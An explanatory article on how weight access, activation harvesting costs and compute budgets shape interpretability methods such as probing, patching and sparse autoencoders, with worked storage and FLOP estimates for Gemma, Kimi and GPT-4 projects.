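# How access to model weights and compute budgets shape interpretability methods

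## What does each interpretability method need from a model?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs. Most current work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which predict how a text continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model until its predictions are good, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers from mechanistic interpretability, a large branch of the field that aims to break a network's computation into parts and causal steps that a person can follow. Other researchers study only how the model behaves.

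Interpretability researchers differ in their access to models and computing power. A developer's own staff can look at every number in their model and usually have plenty of computing power, while a doctoral student may have one graphics card and chat access to a model. What each of them can do depends on what a given method needs, which is easiest to see by following a piece of text through a model.

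### One token through a transformer

Most leading language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of near-identical layers. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good model continues with "Seattle". To do this, it first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's row in a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and serves as the token's starting state.

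That vector then passes through the layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block copies information from earlier tokens to the current one: in each of its "heads", some matrices determine which earlier tokens count and others determine what the head copies from them. The feed-forward block works on every token separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and adds something in return. Neither block overwrites the vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this:

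x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running vector x is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can split its final state into the contributions of individual blocks. Several methods depend on this split.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one, with most of the probability on "Seattle" if the model has learned the landmark's location. A sampling procedure picks one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

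The matrices in this account are the model's weights. They stay the same whatever the prompt, and anyone who has them can run, inspect and alter the model. The vectors the model computes while processing a particular text are its activations, which are lost unless somebody saves them.

Gradients take a little more explaining. Pick one number that matters, say the score F for "Seattle", and ask how much it would change if some internal quantity o moved slightly. Running the calculation backwards through the network answers this for every internal quantity at once. The result is the gradient, ∇F, and for a small change Δ it gives:

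F(o + Δ) − F(o) ≈ ∇F · Δ

One backward pass estimates the results of thousands of separate experiments, but the estimate can be badly wrong when the change is large.

Anyone who holds the weights can compute all of this. The user of a chat application sees only the sampled text. A developer's API (the interface through which other people's programs send requests) may also return the probabilities of the tokens that the model produced. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) knew of no closed model that returns its internal states, and of none since the early systems GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that returns the full output distribution. A user can ask a chatbot how likely its second choice of token was, but the reply is not guaranteed to match the probabilities the model computed.

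### Levels of access

The names for these positions come from security and software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. Most outside evaluators work at this level, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Black-box access can still go beyond what an ordinary customer gets. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) include querying versions of a model from partway through training, or versions that never learned to refuse requests, because the evaluator still sees only text.

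At the other extreme, white-box access gives researchers a model's weights, activations and gradients, and lets them retrain it. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which an outsider can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, but its meaning varies, so the term alone gives a reader little information about what a researcher could see. It usually means black-box access plus something limited, such as output probabilities or a selection of activations. Probabilities let a researcher measure how confident a model is, while activations let them start to look for the reason. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues group fine-tuning with white-box methods. *AI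 Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, uses the term for access to the logs, system prompts and tool records of a deployed product, with no view of the model's internals.

Access to a model's weights does not by itself provide its training data or documentation. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues grade it from minimal, such as a list of the topics and websites that the developer excluded, to comprehensive, which includes the exact make-up of the dataset and a controlled way to search it. This access matters most for studying how a model learned something. Activations may show where a model represents a fact, but tracing how the model learned it may require the training data or saved versions from earlier in training.

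### From fully closed to fully open

Outsiders' access to a model depends mostly on how the developer releases it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven release options. Its examples of the closed options date from 2025 or earlier. The open-weight example here is from November 2026.

| Release option | What outsiders can do | Resulting access | Example |
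|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | None | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use one application | Black-box | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own programs | Black-box, sometimes with output probabilities | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also retrain the model on the developer's servers | Black-box or grey-box, depending on the definition | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
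| Open-weight | Download and run the model | White-box | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Also study the training | White-box plus training data | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without the restrictions | White-box plus training data | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

The selection of open-weight models has changed quickly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In early December, Amazon released an open-source model with 1.1 trillion parameters (weights), which Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) presents as a rival to Moonshot's Kimi K3 on value for money. The leading American developers still keep the weights of their best systems private, as Krywko (2026) noted in *China’s open AI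 strategy is changing the race* when Moonshot announced K3 in July.

Caixin calls Amazon's model "open source" in its headline, a label the press often gives to any model that people can download. Most such models come without their training data, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, is an exception. Its release included the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. But even the larger of the two Olmo 3 models has only 32 billion weights, about a thirty-fourth as many as Amazon's.

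### The methods and what they need

Behavioural testing is the simplest method. Researchers send a model carefully varied prompts, for instance changing only the name on a job application, and infer what the model is doing from the pattern of its answers.

In probing, a researcher records a model's activations on labelled texts, such as true and false statements, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it.

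Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream as the model generates text, to push the output towards some trait. The vector is often the average activation on prompts that show the trait minus the average on prompts that show its opposite.

In patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes accordingly. The Space Needle prompt comes from a patching experiment by Meng and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe. The experimenters added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until "Seattle" became unlikely, then restored clean activations one at a time to see which made "Seattle" likely again. The activations that mattered were in feed-forward blocks at the landmark's name, where the model seems to retrieve the fact, and in later attention blocks at the final token, which carry the fact to where the model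 makes its prediction.

Researchers use dictionary learning because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, ideally with one direction per concept. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

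The table below also includes some related methods. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Circuit discovery searches for the small set of connections that together produce a behaviour. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer group of "verbalisation" methods, which feed activations to a second language model that puts their content into words. The cost column shows the computing needed beyond an ordinary run of the model on the texts being studied.

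| Method | Least access that will do | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Inputs and outputs | None |
| Comparing the model's confidence in different answers | Output probabilities | None |
| Logit lens | Activations and the unembedding matrix | Small |
| Probing | Activations, plus labelled texts | Small |
| Steering | Ability to change activations during a run | Small |
| Gradient attribution | Gradients | Small |
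| Patching | Ability to read and replace activations | Small for a few components, large for a whole model |
| Circuit discovery | Activations, usually gradients as well | Large |
| Verbalisation | Activations, plus a second model | Small without training, large with it |
| Dictionary learning | Activations from a very large body of text | Large |

Few of these methods strictly need a copy of the weights. Most need the researcher to be able to read activations or change them during a run. In practice, whoever can grant that access nearly always holds the weights, so people tend to treat access to activations and access to weights as the same thing.

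Patching requires a separate run of the model for each place tested, so compute grows in proportion to the number of places. In a model with 80 layers, testing the residual stream at every layer and token of a single 10-token prompt takes 800 runs. With access to gradients, a researcher can instead use edge attribution patching to estimate the effect of every connection from two forward runs and one backward run, then check only the promising candidates by actual patching. Better access can therefore reduce the compute needed, so the two columns of the table are not fully independent.

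Dictionary learning takes a lot of compute for several reasons. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer they want to study, and each SAE typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation vector has numbers. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, that is about 65,000 to 524,000 directions. Every training example also requires running the model under study. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that producing activations for a million tokens with Mistral-7B, a fairly small open-weight model, took about 25 times as long as training the paper's own SAE variant on them.

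### Two limits that come apart

A researcher who has a model's weights may still be unable to afford the hardware to run it. At two bytes per weight, a common format, Amazon's model takes up 2.2 terabytes. A laboratory would need 28 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it, before recording any activations. Compressed formats reduce the number of chips, but hardly enough for a typical university budget. The larger Olmo 3 would fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. Even developers of open models have to secure computing. A $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA supported the new systems that Ai2 announced in *Open by design* (2026).

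A well-funded evaluator can send a closed model ten million prompts but can't see its weights or activations. Michaelov and colleagues say that a closed model is not sufficient for mechanistic interpretability. They rate open weights as only "sometimes" sufficient, since some questions also require the training data or code.

A grant doesn't help an evaluator who lacks access to a model's weights, and downloadable weights do little for a laboratory without chips. But the two limits often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI and Anthropic had both the weights and the compute when they trained large sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on their own models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Groups with less of either have relied on less demanding tools. This pattern could appear whether access and money shape the whole field, including which ideas researchers have, or only determine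 who can apply widely shared ideas to the largest models.

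## What does it cost to collect and store activations?

Before researchers can train an SAE, they have to run the model over a large body of text and save its activations, a step known as activation harvesting. Probes also require this step, but on far less text. For SAEs, the saved activations can take up thousands of times as much space as the model. Disk space and computing time follow different formulas, so a project can need little of one and a lot of the other.

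### The size of the recordings

The disk space comes from a simple multiplication:

bytes = tokens × vector width × bytes per number × places recorded

A "place" is one point in one layer, such as the residual stream after layer 20. The model's design sets the width, and the researcher chooses the rest.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this on a large scale for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe training many of these SAEs on 8 billion tokens each and storing every number at 32-bit precision, which takes 4 bytes. The vectors in the 9B model (the one with about 9 billion parameters) are 3,584 numbers wide, according to *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024). For one place, that gives:

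8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 × 1 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

Storing the activations from a single place in the model takes 14 kilobytes per token (a word or less), or 115 terabytes in total. That is 104 tebibytes (TiB), a unit about 10% larger than the terabyte. Lieberum and colleagues put the total at about 100 TiB. The stored activations take up some 6,000 times as much space as the model's weights, which are about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

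DeepMind wanted SAEs for the whole model, so it recorded activations at three places in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream after both. The totals below assume 8 billion tokens and vectors of the same width at all three places. A pebibyte (PiB) is 1,024 TiB.

| Model | Width | Layers | Places | One place | All places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
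| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 26 | 78 | 67 TiB | 5.1 PiB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 42 | 126 | 104 TiB | 12.8 PiB |
| Both | | | 204 | | 17.9 PiB |

Lieberum and colleagues give about 17 PiB. Rounding 104 TiB down to 100 before multiplying would produce roughly this gap. The whole project stored about 20 PiB, because some SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, others covered a few layers of the 27B model, and the team kept a generous reserve of extra tokens.

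DeepMind's next project, a similar collection for the newer Gemma 3 models, needed about five times as much storage. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, presumably most of it activations, compared with about 22.5 petabytes (20 PiB) for the first project. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes several changes that would increase the total. The team covered every layer of five model sizes, including the 27B model. They also trained transcoders for every layer, which need the feed-forward block's input as well as its output, and adapted their networks to the chat versions of the models using activations recorded from conversations.

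Even a small model can produce a very large set of activations. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of dictionary learning on a small transformer, used 100 billion activation vectors of 1 kilobyte each, according to the company's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. The total came to 100 terabytes, close to DeepMind's figure for one place in a far larger model.

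### The computing cost

The computing cost of a harvest is the cost of running the model. A standard approximation comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020): reading one token takes about two arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter, because the model multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a sum. Therefore:

FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Gemma 2 9B has 9.24 billion parameters, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), so 8 billion tokens cost:

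2 × 9.24 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP

A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in a little over four days. Strictly, the formula excludes the embedding matrix, and leaving it out here would lower the result by about a tenth. The formula also ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which would add less than 2% for texts of 1,024 tokens.

This formula does not include the number of places recorded, because a run through the whole model computes every layer's activations anyway. Recording 126 places takes no more arithmetic than recording only the last one, but it takes 126 times the disk space. A researcher who wants only a middle layer can stop the run there and save about half the computing. Covering a whole model is therefore mainly a storage problem, while computing matters more for one layer of a very large model.

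### Storing or regenerating

Researchers can feed each batch of activations to the SAE as the model produces it and then discard the batch, which uses almost no disk space. If they later want to train a second SAE, however, they have to run the model again.

DeepMind chose to store activations rather than regenerate them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also suited the team because they trained SAEs with many different settings on the same activations, especially for sparsity (how few directions the SAE may use for each vector), and wanted to be able to retrain any of them at will.

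They name three conditions that would favour regenerating activations instead of storing them: a hard limit on disk space, disks too slow to keep up with training, or knowing every combination of SAE settings in advance. In the last case, a team can train all its SAEs in parallel on a single stream of activations, so it only has to generate them once.

DeepMind's result may not carry over to a group that rents its equipment, because prices differ. Suppose a laboratory pays $20 a month per terabyte of storage and $2 an hour for the chip in the example above. Keeping the 115 terabytes for 30 days costs about $2,300, while regenerating them takes about 103 chip-hours and costs roughly $200. At these prices, storage pays off only if the laboratory would otherwise rerun the model more than eleven times that month. Google probably pays much less for disk space in its own data centres, and slower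 software would make regenerating more expensive.

Several tools and projects compute activations as they are needed instead of storing them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes a free library that trains SAEs and transcoders this way. According to EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the library can therefore handle very large models and datasets "with zero storage overhead", but trying different settings on the same model and data takes longer than it would with saved activations. The library recovers some of the lost efficiency by training SAEs for many layers at once. One of its example commands trains SAEs on every second layer of the open-weight model Llama 3 8B, using eight graphics cards and at most 48 gigabytes of memory on each. *HobbyLM* (2026), a project to build language models on a hobbyist's budget, also trained one SAE on 50 million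 tokens without saving any activations.

Streaming has few drawbacks for a single SAE with settings chosen beforehand. It becomes a problem when the first result is disappointing, or interesting enough that someone wants to look more closely. Anthropic stores activations for this closer study. To show what a learned direction responds to, its software searches 100 million tokens for the ones that activate the direction most strongly, then calculates the direction's response to the surrounding text. The team had millions of directions to describe and didn't want to rerun the language model for each search.

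### Reading the data back

Storage also creates a problem of speed. An SAE is a very shallow network, so each training step is short, and the disks have to deliver the next batch before the chips run out of work. In an example from Lieberum and colleagues, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch for an SAE with about 131,000 directions in 45 milliseconds. Their batches contained 4,096 vectors, which for the 9B model means:

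4,096 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ÷ 0.045 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^9 bytes per second

This is about 1.2 gibibytes a second, consistent with their statement that one such SAE needs more than 1. At that speed, reading all 8 billion vectors takes about a day. An ordinary hard drive reading 200 megabytes a second would need nearly a week, and the chips would be idle for most of that time. This is less of a problem when training a language model, because each input token is a single integer of a few bytes.

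Ten SAEs that each read the same recording separately would need ten times the disk speed. DeepMind avoided this with shared data servers. Each server read its own slice of the recording and held several batches in memory, and all the SAEs training on the same place in the model requested batches from it, so one read from disk could serve many training runs. Because some runs were slow or crashed, each run kept track of the batches it had processed, and the servers could go through the data again for runs that had fallen behind. As a result, different SAEs did not always see the same data in the same order, but the team considered the gain in efficiency well worth this compromise.

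SAEs that span several layers need still more data per step. McDougall and colleagues note that the input batch grows in proportion to the number of layers.

Activations also need to be shuffled, because the model produces them in the order of the text, and an SAE trained on them in that order may learn patterns that come only from the sequence. At first, Anthropic could shuffle its data on a single chip. When the dataset grew too large for that, the team split the shuffling among many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share. This took hours, and later days.

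The replacement shuffles the data in passes. Each job reads a different part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the next hundredth, and so on. The data then only needs shuffling within each hundredth. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for a petabyte. Lieberum and colleagues only shuffled their activations in groups of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but did not test this systematically.

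### Storing less

A laboratory can also reduce the factors in the storage formula. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four halves the total, and recording one layer instead of 42 reduces it much further. The laboratory can also record fewer tokens, because an SAE needs a lot of training but can train on the same activations more than once.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested how much an SAE's training can reuse the same activations. They fixed the total amount of training and varied the number of different activations, from a fresh one at every step down to a small set that the SAE went through 128 times. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. Explained variance rose quickly as small sets grew, then levelled off. Storing only enough activations to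 come within 0.005 of the best score cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

In the most favourable case, an SAE with about 16,000 directions used 20 million activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, repeating the set 64 times during training. The set took up 152.6 GiB, which fits on a laptop's disk. Without repetition, the same amount of training would have used 1.28 billion activations, which would have taken up 9.54 TiB. An SAE with eight times as many directions needed 160 million activations, or 1.19 TiB.

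Reusing activations also saves computation. If producing activations took 25 times as long as training on them, as in the Mistral-7B measurement described earlier, generating 20 million activations once and training on them 64 times would take about a nineteenth of the total computation needed to train on fresh activations throughout. Koriagin and colleagues give the formula behind this estimate but did not measure running times.

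The results come mainly from single training runs on one layer of one model, though smaller checks on other layers, models and kinds of text showed the same levelling-off. The longest runs used 1.28 billion activations, far fewer than the 8 billion that DeepMind used for many SAEs.

Rare concepts are a more serious worry. If tokens were independent, a concept that appears in a fraction p of them would be absent from a set of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens, a set of 20 million would miss it about 82% of the time. Training on the same set repeatedly can't recover the missing concept, and its absence would barely change an average such as explained variance. An SAE with only 16,000 directions might not have had room for such a rare concept anyway, but someone looking for unusual behaviour in a model still has reason to store more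 activations than this rule suggests.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used another method to fit activations from a wider range of texts into limited storage. It ran the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B over each text in full but kept only 512 activations per text, chosen at random. Discarding the rest did not reduce the computation needed to run the model.

### Harvesting from a trillion-parameter model

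Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations on a much larger scale from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's documentation, lists 1 trillion parameters, 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so the feed-forward part of nearly every layer consists of many alternative blocks. Each token passes through only a few of these blocks and uses about 32 billion parameters in total.

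Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. Simple research code might process 100 tokens a second, and at that speed the job would take 347 days (Goodfire rounds this up to "over a year"). The engineers instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server. Companies use such servers to answer many users at once, so SGLang already had most of the optimisations the engineers needed, but it couldn't save activations.

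Goodfire also avoided the slowest part of running a language model, which is generating text. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. When it reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together. The SAE needed activations from text, but the model didn't have to be writing that text while its activations were collected. Goodfire could therefore prepare the texts beforehand, including the model's own answers, and feed them in as prompts.

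The harvest itself then went as follows:

1. Eight graphics chips, which together form one node, share the work of each layer. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the chips had combined their results, when every chip holds the complete vector and nobody has to assemble it from parts.
2. The software copied each vector to a reserved area of the chip's own memory. This is fast, so the model could carry on with the next layer almost immediately.
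3. A separate process moved the vectors from there to the computer's main memory.
4. Another process sorted, compressed and saved them. Sorting was necessary because the server merges unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into pieces. The software labelled each vector with its text and position, so that researchers could later trace it to the token it came from.

One node processed 14,000 tokens a second this way, and ten nodes processed 140,000. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take about 5.95 hours, which agrees with the six hours Goodfire reports. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same 80 chips would have taken closer to a week.

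The storage figure is also plausible. At two bytes per number, 3 billion vectors of 7,168 numbers take up 43 terabytes. Goodfire's figure is about 33 terabytes after compression, roughly a quarter less.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count towards the compute. The trillion-parameter model Goodfire used has 32 billion active parameters per token, so collecting activations from 3 billion tokens took about 2 × 32 billion × 3 billion, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That is only about 30% more than for 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. But all trillion parameters have to be in memory before the model can process any tokens, and Goodfire needed eight chips for each copy of the model.

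Other researchers no longer have to write this kind of software themselves. *vLLM-Lens*, a free add-on for another inference server, vLLM, extracts activations from the residual stream and has run on models of up to a trillion parameters. In its developers' tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, it was about eight times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library and only about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. They had optimised the tool for the computers used in these tests, so it may compare less well on other hardware. They also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, in less than five minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips.

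## Why was dictionary learning scaled up mainly inside companies?

Many small research groups can afford to train a single SAE on activations from one layer of a mid-sized open-weight model. It is much more expensive to cover every layer of a model in several sizes, or to build a dictionary of millions of directions for a frontier model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba have carried out most of these larger projects. Outside researchers could not have done this work on Claude or GPT-4 because they didn't have the weights. But anyone could download Google's Gemma 2 or Alibaba's Qwen3, so costs and engineering must explain why the large projects on those models were also done mainly inside companies.

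### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x of n numbers, the encoder computes a score for each of M directions:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix with M rows and n columns, b_enc is a list of M offsets, and σ is a function that turns most of the scores into zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions that still have a score:

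x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. For the token "Needle" in the Space Needle prompt, a good SAE might give a high score to a "landmark" direction, lower scores to a "Seattle" direction and a few others, and zero to the rest. Researchers work out what the directions mean only after training, by reading the texts that produce high scores.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss as small as possible:

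loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The penalty rises as the SAE uses more directions, and researchers set its weight, λ. Without a penalty, an SAE could reconstruct x accurately by combining thousands of directions that mean nothing individually.

The penalty can simply be the sum of the scores, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. But training can also lower this penalty by shrinking every score, so the SAE understates how strongly a concept is present. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the problem with a function called TopK, which keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. DeepMind preferred JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold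 for each direction, and penalised the number of non-zero scores. With JumpReLU, a complicated token can use more directions than a simple one.

Researchers make the dictionary much wider than the activation vector because of the hypothesis, called superposition, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which superposition would explain. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The network can give each concept one of these directions, and the resulting interference is tolerable because only a few concepts are present in any one token.

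An SAE that is meant to recover all the concepts therefore needs more directions than the vector has numbers. Infinitely many combinations of those directions would reproduce the same vector, but sparsity makes the problem solvable because very few of them use only a handful of directions. Finding the best sparse combination exactly is still extremely hard, and older dictionary-learning algorithms search for a good one separately for each vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these algorithms, then chose the SAE because its encoder estimates a combination in one step, which let it handle much larger datasets. They also worried that the older algorithms were too powerful and might recover information that the network can't use.

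Researchers have no reliable way to choose the sparsity penalty λ or the dictionary width M in advance. When Cunningham and colleagues varied λ, dictionaries became steadily less accurate as they became sparser, and no value was clearly best. In a wider dictionary, a broad concept often splits into several narrower ones, and either version may be more useful, depending on the question. Collections of SAEs for general use therefore tend to include several widths and sparsity levels, which multiplies the compute needed to train them.

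### What it costs to train one

The encoder and decoder matrices each have n × M weights. For each token, training needs about two operations per weight to compute the reconstruction and another four to work out how to improve it:

FLOP ≈ 6 × SAE parameters × tokens

An SAE with 131,072 directions for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 billion tokens, has 2 × 3,584 × 131,072 ≈ 940 million parameters, so its training costs:

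6 × 9.4 × 10^8 × 8 × 10^9 ≈ 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP

DeepMind's timings are consistent with this. Its eight chips took 45 milliseconds per batch, which works out to about 5 × 10^14 operations a second by the formula. That is roughly half the chips' theoretical maximum, and Lieberum and colleagues report 50.8%.

Training this SAE takes about a third as much compute as the harvest, which took 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates total compute by adding the two amounts, which are equal when the SAEs have a third as many parameters as the model. One harvest can be used to train any number of SAEs, so for Gemma 2 9B, training four SAEs of this size takes more compute than the harvest. From then on, the total depends mainly on how many layers, places, widths and sparsity levels the team wants.

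A small budget is enough to train a single SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training on 300 million tokens took about three hours on one H100, which costs about $6 at the rental price assumed earlier. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 directions on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 500 million tokens and one graphics card for each SAE.

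The formula leaves out how well the software uses the hardware, which can greatly affect GPU time. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for an SAE on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, and 352 A100-hours for one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The second model is slightly smaller and the training text was the same, so the formula would have predicted fewer hours for it.

Trying out settings and testing the results can take far more compute than the final run. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), most single-layer transcoders took about three hours each on an H200 chip, but all the runs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours in total. Training the language-model SAEs in the benchmark study mentioned above took about 84 H100-hours, and evaluating snapshots of them took 500 to 650. Studying many layers also requires more hardware. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning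 via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used 32 H200 chips to train a transcoder for each feed-forward block it studied in Llama 3.1 8B.

### From small models to GPT-4

In autumn 2023, two groups published the papers that made SAEs popular for language models. Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked at EleutherAI, studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activations, with up to three passes through the data. Training each one took less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing through EleutherAI.

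To test the results, they had GPT-4 describe each direction from a few texts and GPT-3.5 predict from the description where else the direction would be active. The predictions were more accurate for the SAE's directions than for single neurons or for directions from standard statistical methods, although the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The SAEs also lost information. When the group replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next one as hard to predict.)

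Bricken and colleagues worked at Anthropic, but their model was even simpler, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues collected. (Anthropic's later engineering article gives 100 billion, which is the number of tokens the paper lists for training the transformer.) The team judged that more data made the directions "sharper" and easier to interpret. By the formula, training even the widest dictionary took only about 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which a chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in under five hours. The team published 90 dictionaries, so the whole project took more compute, but a well-equipped university could have afforded it.

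The scale increased in 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest SAE had 34 million directions. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million directions, which they had trained on 40 billion tokens. Both teams studied the residual stream at a single layer. OpenAI chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, where it expected to find many concepts not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

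OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's vectors. If they were as narrow as Gemma 2 9B's, which is very unlikely, the formula would give about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP for this one SAE, or 640 times as much as for the Gemma SAE above. OpenAI reduced the arithmetic with sparse kernels, low-level programs that skip multiplications by zero. A training step has six large multiplications of about equal size. In the first, the encoder compares the vector with all 16 million directions to find the active ones. The other five need only the active directions, so sparse kernels can cut the total by a factor of up to six. Gao and colleagues write that a naive implementation can be ten times slower at the largest scales.

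Memory was another obstacle. The team's largest SAE was too wide to fit on one chip, so they split it into 512 parts. This was awkward because the usual methods divide a network by layers, and an SAE has almost none.

Large dictionaries can also waste compute on "dead" directions, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million directions in Anthropic's SAE were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% died without countermeasures. To reduce this, they started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and added a second loss that kept training the dead directions, which increased compute by about 10%. Only 7% of the directions in the GPT-4 SAE were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones. That is more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice as wide, though on a different model.

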